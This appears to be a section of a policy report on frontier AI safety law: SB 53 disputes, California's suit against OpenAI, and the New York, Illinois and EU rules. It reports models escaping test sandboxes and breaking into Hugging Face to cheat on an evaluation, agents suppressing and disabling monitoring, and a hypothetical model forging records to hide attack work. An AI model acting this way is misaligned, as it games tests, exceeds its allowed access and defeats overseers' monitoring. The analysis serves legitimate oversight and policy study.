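The law's first public test came within weeks. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's complaint that this rating should have triggered extra safeguards against misalignment, meaning behavior such as deceiving the developer, sabotaging its research or hiding abilities. OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. It had not yet published its separate legal framework, and the complaint treated the Preparedness Framework as binding.

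OpenAI answered in the model's system card, the safety report it publishes with a release. It wrote that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internally deployed model with a High rating needed the safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods), and it found no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this.

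There is little dispute about the safeguards. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledges in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. The dispute is almost entirely about whether the model had to have long-range autonomy for the safeguards to be required, and whether it did.

OpenAI's evidence on the second point was weak because it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and the judgment of its own experts. Elsewhere, the system card describes results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy" on simulated cyberattacks. A US government testing body also found that the model was still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours. But the model failed every challenge in an outside firm's test of multi-stage attacks.

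OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It gave the model a High cyber rating because it couldn't rule out that level of ability, but treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that ability. A company that applied the cautious approach to both would have put the safeguards in place.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, sided with OpenAI's critics, saying the framework's wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me." If a court had to decide, OpenAI's good faith might not help much, because SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, and the same logic seems to apply to a company that writes its own duties. But a court may hesitate to penalize a company for breaking a rule that it sincerely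 read another way. OpenAI could have avoided the question by amending the framework before the release and publishing its reasons, which the law allows.

The second complaint concerns the newer legal framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported in September that the Midas Project was alleging at least three violations that year. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It had not published a risk tier for any of them in any of the framework's four categories: cyber offense, weapons ranging from chemical to nuclear, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

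OpenAI replied that it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the legal document as an explanation of how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements." This is awkward for OpenAI because the legal document is the one SB 53 obliges it to follow.

The complaint is stronger for loss of control than for cybersecurity or manipulation. OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest rating, which describes much the same ability as the legal framework's top cyber tier, so leaving out the tier looks like a labeling failure. For manipulation, OpenAI sets no tiers in the legal framework and calls its approach exploratory. Omitting loss of control is more serious because OpenAI says in the framework that it currently estimates the severity and probability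 of this risk, and SB 53 requires a summary of each such assessment and its results by the time of release. The Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework has no loss-of-control category. OpenAI might answer that it tests for AI self-improvement, which the legal framework places under loss of control, but those tests don't cover deception or the evasion of monitoring.

Neither complaint has produced a public finding. In February the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it has announced no SB 53 penalty since. The state sued OpenAI in November over its models' July intrusion into the AI company Hugging Face, but the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) describes claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices. Even if a court accepted all three alleged violations, OpenAI would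 pay at most $3 million under SB 53. A ruling on how to interpret a developer's framework would matter far more than that penalty, both to OpenAI and to the other developers that have to write one.

### Anthropic and its acceleration threshold

Anthropic's reading of its own policy had a different outcome, largely because outsiders could see more of the evidence. Its Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, since risks would then outpace safety work. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report defined this as doubling the pace of progress from before AI began to help. Anthropic judged that it had not reached the threshold, but was less confident of this than before.

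METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, had already questioned an earlier judgment of this kind. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. METR later reviewed the August report and concluded in November that the report understated the acceleration.

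By then METR had much better evidence. Anthropic had given it about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and let it interview employees. On November 5 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for most of the increase. The plausible range was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The central estimate was almost exactly at Anthropic's threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared the report with the policy and thought the company had already crossed it.

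Five days later, in an amended securities filing ahead of its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models." Under the policy, an expected acceleration is enough to meet the threshold. Anthropic accepted the conclusion without conceding that current models had already passed the threshold, so it did not directly contradict its August report.

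METR could not compel any of this. It takes no payment for its evaluations but depends on companies for access. Anthropic redacted much of the report, and Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. When a developer redacts a document that SB 53 requires, it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. Those rules don't apply to a report that METR writes by invitation.

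As Gallagher describes the two documents, the threshold isn't part of the framework that Anthropic published for SB 53 either. If Anthropic had misread the threshold, the state would have had to argue that the company's public statements were misleading, which is harder to prove than a breach of the framework.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has described why a company might misread its own threshold. The policy required Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't meet certain safety standards. Karnofsky said this created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause in February 2026, so admitting in November that it had met a threshold had less serious consequences than it once might have.

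This is a problem for SB 53. A company has a reason to assess itself leniently when its assessment triggers burdensome duties. If the assessment has few consequences, the company can be candid, but the public gains only information. OpenAI's conduct fits this too: it gave Astra the highest cyber rating in its voluntary framework but published no tiers under the binding one. Two companies are a small sample, and both may have had other reasons. The obvious remedy is for someone other than the developer to decide whether a model has reached a threshold, but SB 53 doesn't provide for that.

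### What California still has to decide

Singer and colleagues expect early decisions on three questions to shape California's approach for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident reports. They recommend that the state build up its evaluation capacity, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They consider SB 53 a critical first step and say more steps should follow.

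By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify this. Both considerations weigh against basing coverage on a model's abilities. Only the Legislature can adopt the changes, so the 10^26 threshold could stay in place even if the department recommends a different one.

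The level of detail is harder to regulate, since SB 53 gives no agency the power to write rules on what a framework must contain. That leaves the Attorney General, who can set expectations by suing over a thin framework, or the Legislature, which can add minimum contents. The cases so far suggest that a developer could start by stating what evidence would show that a model has reached each threshold, who makes that decision, and what happens when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI would then have had to settle in its framework, beforehand, whether a lack of evidence about autonomy counts for or against the safeguards. Developers would still choose their own tests and safeguards.

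All of this requires officials who understand the technology, and they come from a small community. Cuéllar, who worked on the Carnegie report, has since joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, one of its writers, has moved to the Office of Emergency Services, which will receive the incident reports. The state needs people like Chen, but it will be competing for them with the companies it oversees, which can pay far more.

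The Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report that developers submit, and may pass reports on to the Governor, the Legislature or federal agencies. However, it may receive few reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* noted that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Within weeks, OpenAI was asking California to add rules to the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. The office's annual reports on incidents begin in January 2027, and may leave out most of the events that officials would learn from unless the Legislature widens the law's definition of an incident.

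## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California interpreted SB 53 as not requiring OpenAI to report the intrusion, but still sued OpenAI under two older and much broader laws.

### The intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced their safeguards because it expected the test environment, which it believed was cut off from the internet, to contain them. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* identifies two of the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. The models escaped the environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, to find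 information that would help them cheat on the test.

Hugging Face discovered and stopped the intrusion. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face contacted it days later. It disclosed the incident on July 21.

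Other developers had similar problems. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* recounts that Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organizations. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI has since told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Attorney General Rob Bonta speaks of "80 known incidents," but IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

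### Why SB 53 did not cover it

The state said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, an event is a critical safety incident if it fits any one of the definition's four clauses.

| Clause, in brief | What fits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury | Little. The agents entered Hugging Face's systems to find test information | Access to frontier model weights; any injury |
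| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes | The conduct: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, by models that had escaped their developer's control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | The loss of control | Any injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The models got around OpenAI's controls, and the test was of hacking ability, not deception | Possibly the deception; possibly the increase in catastrophic risk |

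The first three clauses clearly don't apply. Nobody was hurt, and Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, reports that the attack did no serious damage.

The fourth is more debatable. Escaping from a test environment is not necessarily deception, but the state now alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior." If they did so during this attack, much would depend on whether the attack demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents breaking into a real company without instructions to do so looks like evidence that it did. OpenAI could answer that the agents were pursuing a narrow goal and that little harm followed. One can reasonably argue that OpenAI had to report the attack, but the state did not make that argument.

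A later discovery fits the fourth clause better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The exception for tests designed to elicit deception would probably not apply, because the agents were already in use. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law.

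State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the earlier bill. SB 1047's definition of an incident supports this view. The bill would have given developers 72 hours to report any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI could still have disputed that the intrusion increased the risk, but it would have found it harder to justify not reporting it.

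Newsom had promoted SB 53 as cutting-edge. After the intrusion, he signed two more bills on AI safeguards and an executive order that aims to speed up state oversight and calls for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In September, Wiener joined the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws in asking AI companies to negotiate a pact on the pace of development, with outside verification. The three lawmakers expected AI to advance faster than governments could act, as KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported.

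OpenAI's proposal to amend SB 53, published on August 22, comes close to describing the Hugging Face case. It would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This is only a duty to monitor, so to make such an intrusion reportable, the Legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident, most simply by deleting the injury requirement from the third clause. With that change, the Office of Emergency Services might have received more than 80 reports from OpenAI alone. Most might have been minor, but even a small staff could read that many.

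### From investigation to complaint

California Attorney General Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that a coalition of 15 states was also demanding information from the company. At the end of September, Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena that also covered other cybersecurity incidents. OpenAI said it looked forward to providing information. Bonta alleges that the company then supplied little beyond public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

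Bonta sued on November 16 in San Francisco Superior Court and made two claims. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. In one example reported by IBTimes UK, OpenAI models allegedly reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

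The second claim is public nuisance, which lets the government stop conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. Whether conduct is unreasonable depends partly on how its harm compares with its usefulness. According to IBTimes UK's summary, the state argues that the harm unsafe testing could do to companies, public bodies and internet users outweighs its value to society.

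The state makes no separate claim under SB 53. But a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law, so a violation of SB 53 could become part of the first claim. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own internal policies is already close to alleging a breach of SB 53's central requirement, that a developer follow its published framework. Under the Unfair Competition Law, the state can rely on promises OpenAI made anywhere.

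Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, says that Bonta approved OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state has not made breach of this agreement a separate claim either, although a judge would probably find its specific promises easier to apply than a general duty to avoid unfairness.

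The state wants court orders that would change how OpenAI develops and tests models. It also wants OpenAI to return money gained through unfair competition, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay $2,500 per violation for each of the two named defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court treated each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

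The total could be far higher if the court counted misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted well over 100,000 violations. No one can reliably predict OpenAI's penalty until a court decides what to count as a violation.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also temporarily paused part of its work on frontier models.

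The objection that OpenAI is being singled out has some merit. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR has testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompts to restrain them. But a common practice can still be unsafe, and Bonta has said that his office is looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well.

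The case is at an early stage. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so a ruling on whether the state's claims are legally sound is unlikely before 2027.

### Enforcement through general law

The main advantage of general law is its breadth. The Legislature had to decide in advance which incidents SB 53 would cover, and it left out a cyberattack that hurt nobody. Bonta could respond without waiting for the Legislature to amend the statute. General law also lets a court order changes to a company's conduct, while SB 53's own sanction is a fine.

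Bonta's lawsuit also came quickly, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack, but a final judgment could take years. Santa Clara County sued lead paint manufacturers in 2000. The case became a public nuisance action by ten California cities and counties, and the last companies settled for $305 million in 2019. By the time a court decided what was wrong with OpenAI's July 2026 testing, OpenAI would probably be testing very different models in very different ways. A judge can order temporary changes much sooner, but only on incomplete evidence, which is a particular problem if OpenAI has withheld as much as the state alleges.

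Fair notice is a bigger problem for the state's allegations about containment and detection than for those about OpenAI's public statements. OpenAI knew what it had told the public about its testing, so it has little basis to object if a court compares those statements with the facts. It had less warning of how strictly a court would expect it to isolate a model under test, or how quickly it had to detect an escape, because no statute or regulation set a standard for either. Older hacking laws don't settle what OpenAI was required to do. California's computer crime statute, for example, applies to people who knowingly access a system without permission, and OpenAI says that no human directed the agents' actions.

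The outcomes of public nuisance claims are especially hard to predict. In the lead paint case, California's courts held companies responsible for promoting the paint decades earlier, when it was legal to sell, because they had known of the danger. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson and refused to extend nuisance law to the marketing of a legal product. California's precedent helps Bonta, but a developer facing similar suits in several states could be held to different standards.

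A judge in the OpenAI case would also have to assess technical questions that specialists still disagree about, such as how much one AI system can be trusted to monitor another. Courts can hear expert witnesses, and a settlement could appoint an independent monitor to check OpenAI's work. The state will need its own expertise to propose workable orders. Hirst and Hossain, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, describe Bonta's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists." Even a well-designed order would bind only OpenAI, though Anthropic, Meta and Google could study it for clues about what a court expects of them.

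The most serious drawback may be that the lawsuit discourages disclosure. The state relies partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including the 80 losses of control, the October report about agents disabling monitoring, and research published a month later that found more capable models harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it should investigate and publish less. A broader reporting duty would weaken this incentive, because hiding an incident would be a violation. An SB 53 incident report needs only a short description of what happened, so it would not replace an investigation. But the duty would let officials ask questions within weeks, without depending on the victim or the developer to make the incident public.

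### Other suits against AI developers

Most of the other state cases concern harm to users of ChatGPT. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1. The Florida Attorney General accused them of putting speed to market above users' safety. PPC Land (2026) reported ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance. The state asked for an injunction, damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. In October eight more attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and encourages violence and suicide. Courts have more experience with claims like these, that a company misled identifiable customers about its product's safety. Hugging Face, by contrast, was harmed by a test, and its loss did not depend on believing anything OpenAI had said.

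Four nonprofits went much further on November 12, when they sued to halt development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with Public Citizen and two other groups, targets Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI businesses. The groups argue that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. They rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a roughly 25% chance AI will go "really, really badly."

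The nonprofits' suit, like Bonta's first claim, relies on the Unfair Competition Law, so a San Francisco judge could face requests to fix one company's testing and to stop five companies' frontier research under the same brief wording. Since 2004, private plaintiffs, unlike Bonta, have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. A risk of future catastrophe is not enough on its own.

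## New York and Illinois: a supervising office and outside audits

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, and each added a form of oversight that California lacks. New York created a permanent office to supervise developers, and Illinois will require a yearly outside audit. Both laws take effect on January 1, 2027, but Illinois's audits start a year later.

### How New York's bill changed

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version resembled California's vetoed SB 1047 more than SB 53. It prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm" (DLA Piper, 2025). Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The bill had originally required outside auditors,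 but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an earlier amendment removed that requirement.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to rewrite it. In a memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity." The rewrite became law on March 27, 2026.

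The final version of New York's RAISE Act dropped the deployment ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. It also changed which companies have the heavier duties. The original covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The final version uses California's revenue test instead, so like California's law, it misses well-funded startups with few sales. It is stricter than the original in one respect, since it lowered the casualty threshold for the harms it addresses from 100 people to just over 50.

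The final text, published by the New York State Senate, keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Its rule on safety frameworks differs slightly from California's. California requires a framework to describe the developer's approach to each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each one. A company that promises to consult outside experts "where appropriate" would find it harder to argue that it has met New York's requirement.

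### A supervisor as well as a prosecutor

The new office, Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is part of the Department of Financial Services, which supervises New York's banks and insurers. From January, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that gives its addresses, main owners and contacts. It must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reported that the state has budgeted $10.4 million to carry out the act. If five developers split that equally, each would pay about $2 million. After a hearing, DIGIT can fine a developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file.

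DIGIT may also adopt regulations "as needed" to implement the act, whereas no California agency can make rules about the contents of a safety framework. A rule on what counts as "in detail," such as one requiring developers to name the tests they will run, would seem to qualify. A rule setting a maximum acceptable level of risk would be much easier to challenge in court, because the legislature removed that kind of standard from the bill.

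DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet, and the department's guidance so far is about filing. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that developers should register by January 1 and send their summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

A prosecutor usually interprets a law publicly only by suing a particular company after the event, while a supervisor can explain its interpretation to every developer in advance. For example, a supervisor that had read OpenAI's framework before the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute could have asked what the ambiguous sentence about extra safeguards meant, and then told every developer how it would read similar wording.

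The law firm Jones Walker may be optimistic in expecting DIGIT to examine AI developers as intensively as the department examines financial companies for cybersecurity, with detailed document requests and settlements that require changes in how a company operates. The RAISE Act does not expressly let DIGIT inspect a developer's records or order changes to its framework, and DIGIT's own fines cover only registration and fees. The Attorney General has to sue over anything else. Attorney General Letitia James created a unit in November to lead this work, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). A developer that disagrees with DIGIT can therefore wait to see whether James's office takes up the case.

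Spangler (2026) reported in September, in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, that DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, formerly ran compliance at an AI security company. More staff were due to follow. A new research center at Binghamton University will also support DIGIT by evaluating advanced AI systems and helping review companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

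A standing supervisor may settle questions privately. Incident reports and internal-use risk summaries are exempt from New York's public records law, so if DIGIT accepts a lenient reading in a meeting, outsiders may never find out. DIGIT could reduce this risk by publishing its interpretations, but the act doesn't require it to.

### What Illinois's auditors will check

Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Like New York, Illinois will have registration, a 72-hour deadline and the same maximum penalties, but its outside audits have no precedent in US frontier AI law.

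From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the act's framework requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the audit report must cover whether the developer substantially complied, any material deviations, the developer's internal controls and governance, the audit's methods, and any conflicts of interest. The auditor must have demonstrated competence in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

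The developer must also give the auditor whatever is reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

An auditor who finds that a developer released a model without running a test the developer had promised in its framework must disclose the lapse in the audit report if it is material. The Attorney General can then seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation or $3 million for a later one. Morrison Foerster's account describes no requirement that the developer withdraw the model or adopt the auditor's recommendations. The audit mainly makes broken promises easier to discover and provides evidence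 that the Attorney General would otherwise have to look for.

This kind of audit doesn't tell the public whether the developer's promise was adequate. For example, a framework might commit the developer to testing how much a model helps beginners plan the production of a dangerous virus, and to delaying release if the beginners' scores rise by more than 20%. A compliance auditor would check that the test took place, that it used the version the company released, and that managers acted on the result. Someone assessing the plan itself would have to ask whether the test resembles real laboratory work and whether the 20% threshold is too lenient. A developer whose model raised scores by 19% could pass the audit even if the model were dangerous.

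In practice the distinction is less sharp. Wilson Sonsini says the report must also recommend improvements, and a confident auditor could use that section to criticize the threshold. An auditor could also find that a framework omits a subject the act requires. But audits strengthen the incentive SB 53 already gives developers to write vague plans. The Binghamton center's reviews come closer to assessing whether plans are good enough, though New York has not said the center can reject one.

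### One incident under three deadlines

All three states define a critical safety incident the same way, so one example can show how their deadlines differ. A developer's staff in San Francisco, New York and Chicago use an unreleased model for research. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices that some monitoring alerts are missing. At 9 a.m. on Wednesday, investigators discover that while the model was writing software for attacking electrical grids, it suppressed the alerts and forged records to hide that it had done so. Nobody has been hurt, but the model has deceived its developer in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. On Friday, March 12, the company's safety committee formally classifies the event as a critical safety incident.

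| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe so | Learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred |
| Time allowed | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Report due | Thursday, March 18 | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. | Saturday, March 6, 9 a.m. |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, which may pass it to the Attorney General | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
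| First annual report likely to include it | January 2028 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

On Saturday morning, New York and Illinois would know the date of the incident, why it qualified, whether it involved internal use, and briefly what happened. They would probably not know how the model avoided detection for so long, since the company might not know either. California might hear nothing for another 12 days. A sensible company would probably send all three reports together, and if it didn't, DIGIT could forward its copy to California.

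Under New York's wording, the company could argue that its clock started with the committee's decision on March 12, which would move the deadline to March 15. National Law Review warns companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation, and this seems right, because otherwise a developer could delay its report by postponing a meeting. Illinois avoids this problem by counting only from reasonable belief.

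If investigators learned at noon on Thursday that the model had also gained control of a hospital's ventilators, each of the three laws would require the company to warn the police or another suitable authority by noon on Friday, so the state AI offices might not be told first.

New York's act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If the company in this example had kept its model entirely in California, it would have owed DIGIT no report, even if it sold other models to millions of New Yorkers.

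A short deadline also doesn't help if the incident isn't reportable. New York and Illinois copied the definition, so the intrusion into Hugging Face would probably have fallen outside their laws too. But New York may be able to fix this without new legislation. The RAISE Act lets DIGIT consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency, and these could plausibly cover serious intrusions that injure nobody. A developer might object that the legislature defined incidents narrowly on purpose, so DIGIT would need to be ready to defend the rule in court.

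### Cost, duplication and the supply of auditors

Critics have mostly attacked the laws as a costly patchwork. A White House official told Spangler that conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published by the investment firm a16z, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that proposals in New York and California might violate constitutional limits on state power over interstate commerce, because they risked imposing costs on other states that far outweighed their local benefits. The paper predates New York's rewrite, and its argument is considerably weaker when applied to the final act.

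The reply is that the three laws are mostly the same. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template, and the industry group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed New York's alignment with California as a step toward reducing the patchwork. OpenAI, which had warned California about burdensome state rules in 2025, endorsed SB 315. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI's view that the three states are starting to create "a de facto national framework."

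Some duplication remains, because developers will register in two states, pay two sets of fees and report incidents to three states. These are small burdens for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already publish safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. The complaint about a patchwork of state laws would become more serious if DIGIT required a framework that differed from what California and Illinois accept.

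Audits are a new cost, and the supply of auditors is uncertain. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy, warns that the audit industry doesn't yet exist at scale. Only a few developers will need an auditor in 2028, and they have had since July 2026 to find one. But the law's competence requirement rules out firms that know only general compliance work. METR, one of the few organizations with relevant experience, spent weeks on a single question about Anthropic. An accounting firm with a few specialists could probably check whether a developer ran the tests it promised. It would be much harder to find people outside the AI companies who could judge whether those tests were good enough.

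## The European Union: binding duties, a voluntary code and compliance talks

The US state laws mostly hold developers to safety plans they write themselves. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whether or not their plans promise to do so. A voluntary code of practice supplies most of the detail. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. The office prefers to begin with private talks and has had formal powers only since August 2, 2026.

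### What the AI Act requires of developers

The rules cover any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the European Commission's questions and answers. The AI Office generally treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. That is a thousandth of the US state threshold, so the basic duties apply to far more companies. Each company must write technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

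Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk. The definition reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* describes this as a risk specific to highly capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, for example because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety or society as a whole. The Act presumes that models above 10^25 operations carry this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

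Article 55 then imposes four duties, in very general terms.

| Duty | Wording, in brief | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Test the model by standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | Which tests to run, and which results call for action |
| Risk mitigation | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | How much risk may remain |
| Incident reporting | Report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" | What is serious, and how many days are too many |
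| Security | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately | Which attackers the protection must stop |

These are principles, with few specific rules, so a developer that faithfully follows a weak plan could still be breaking the law.

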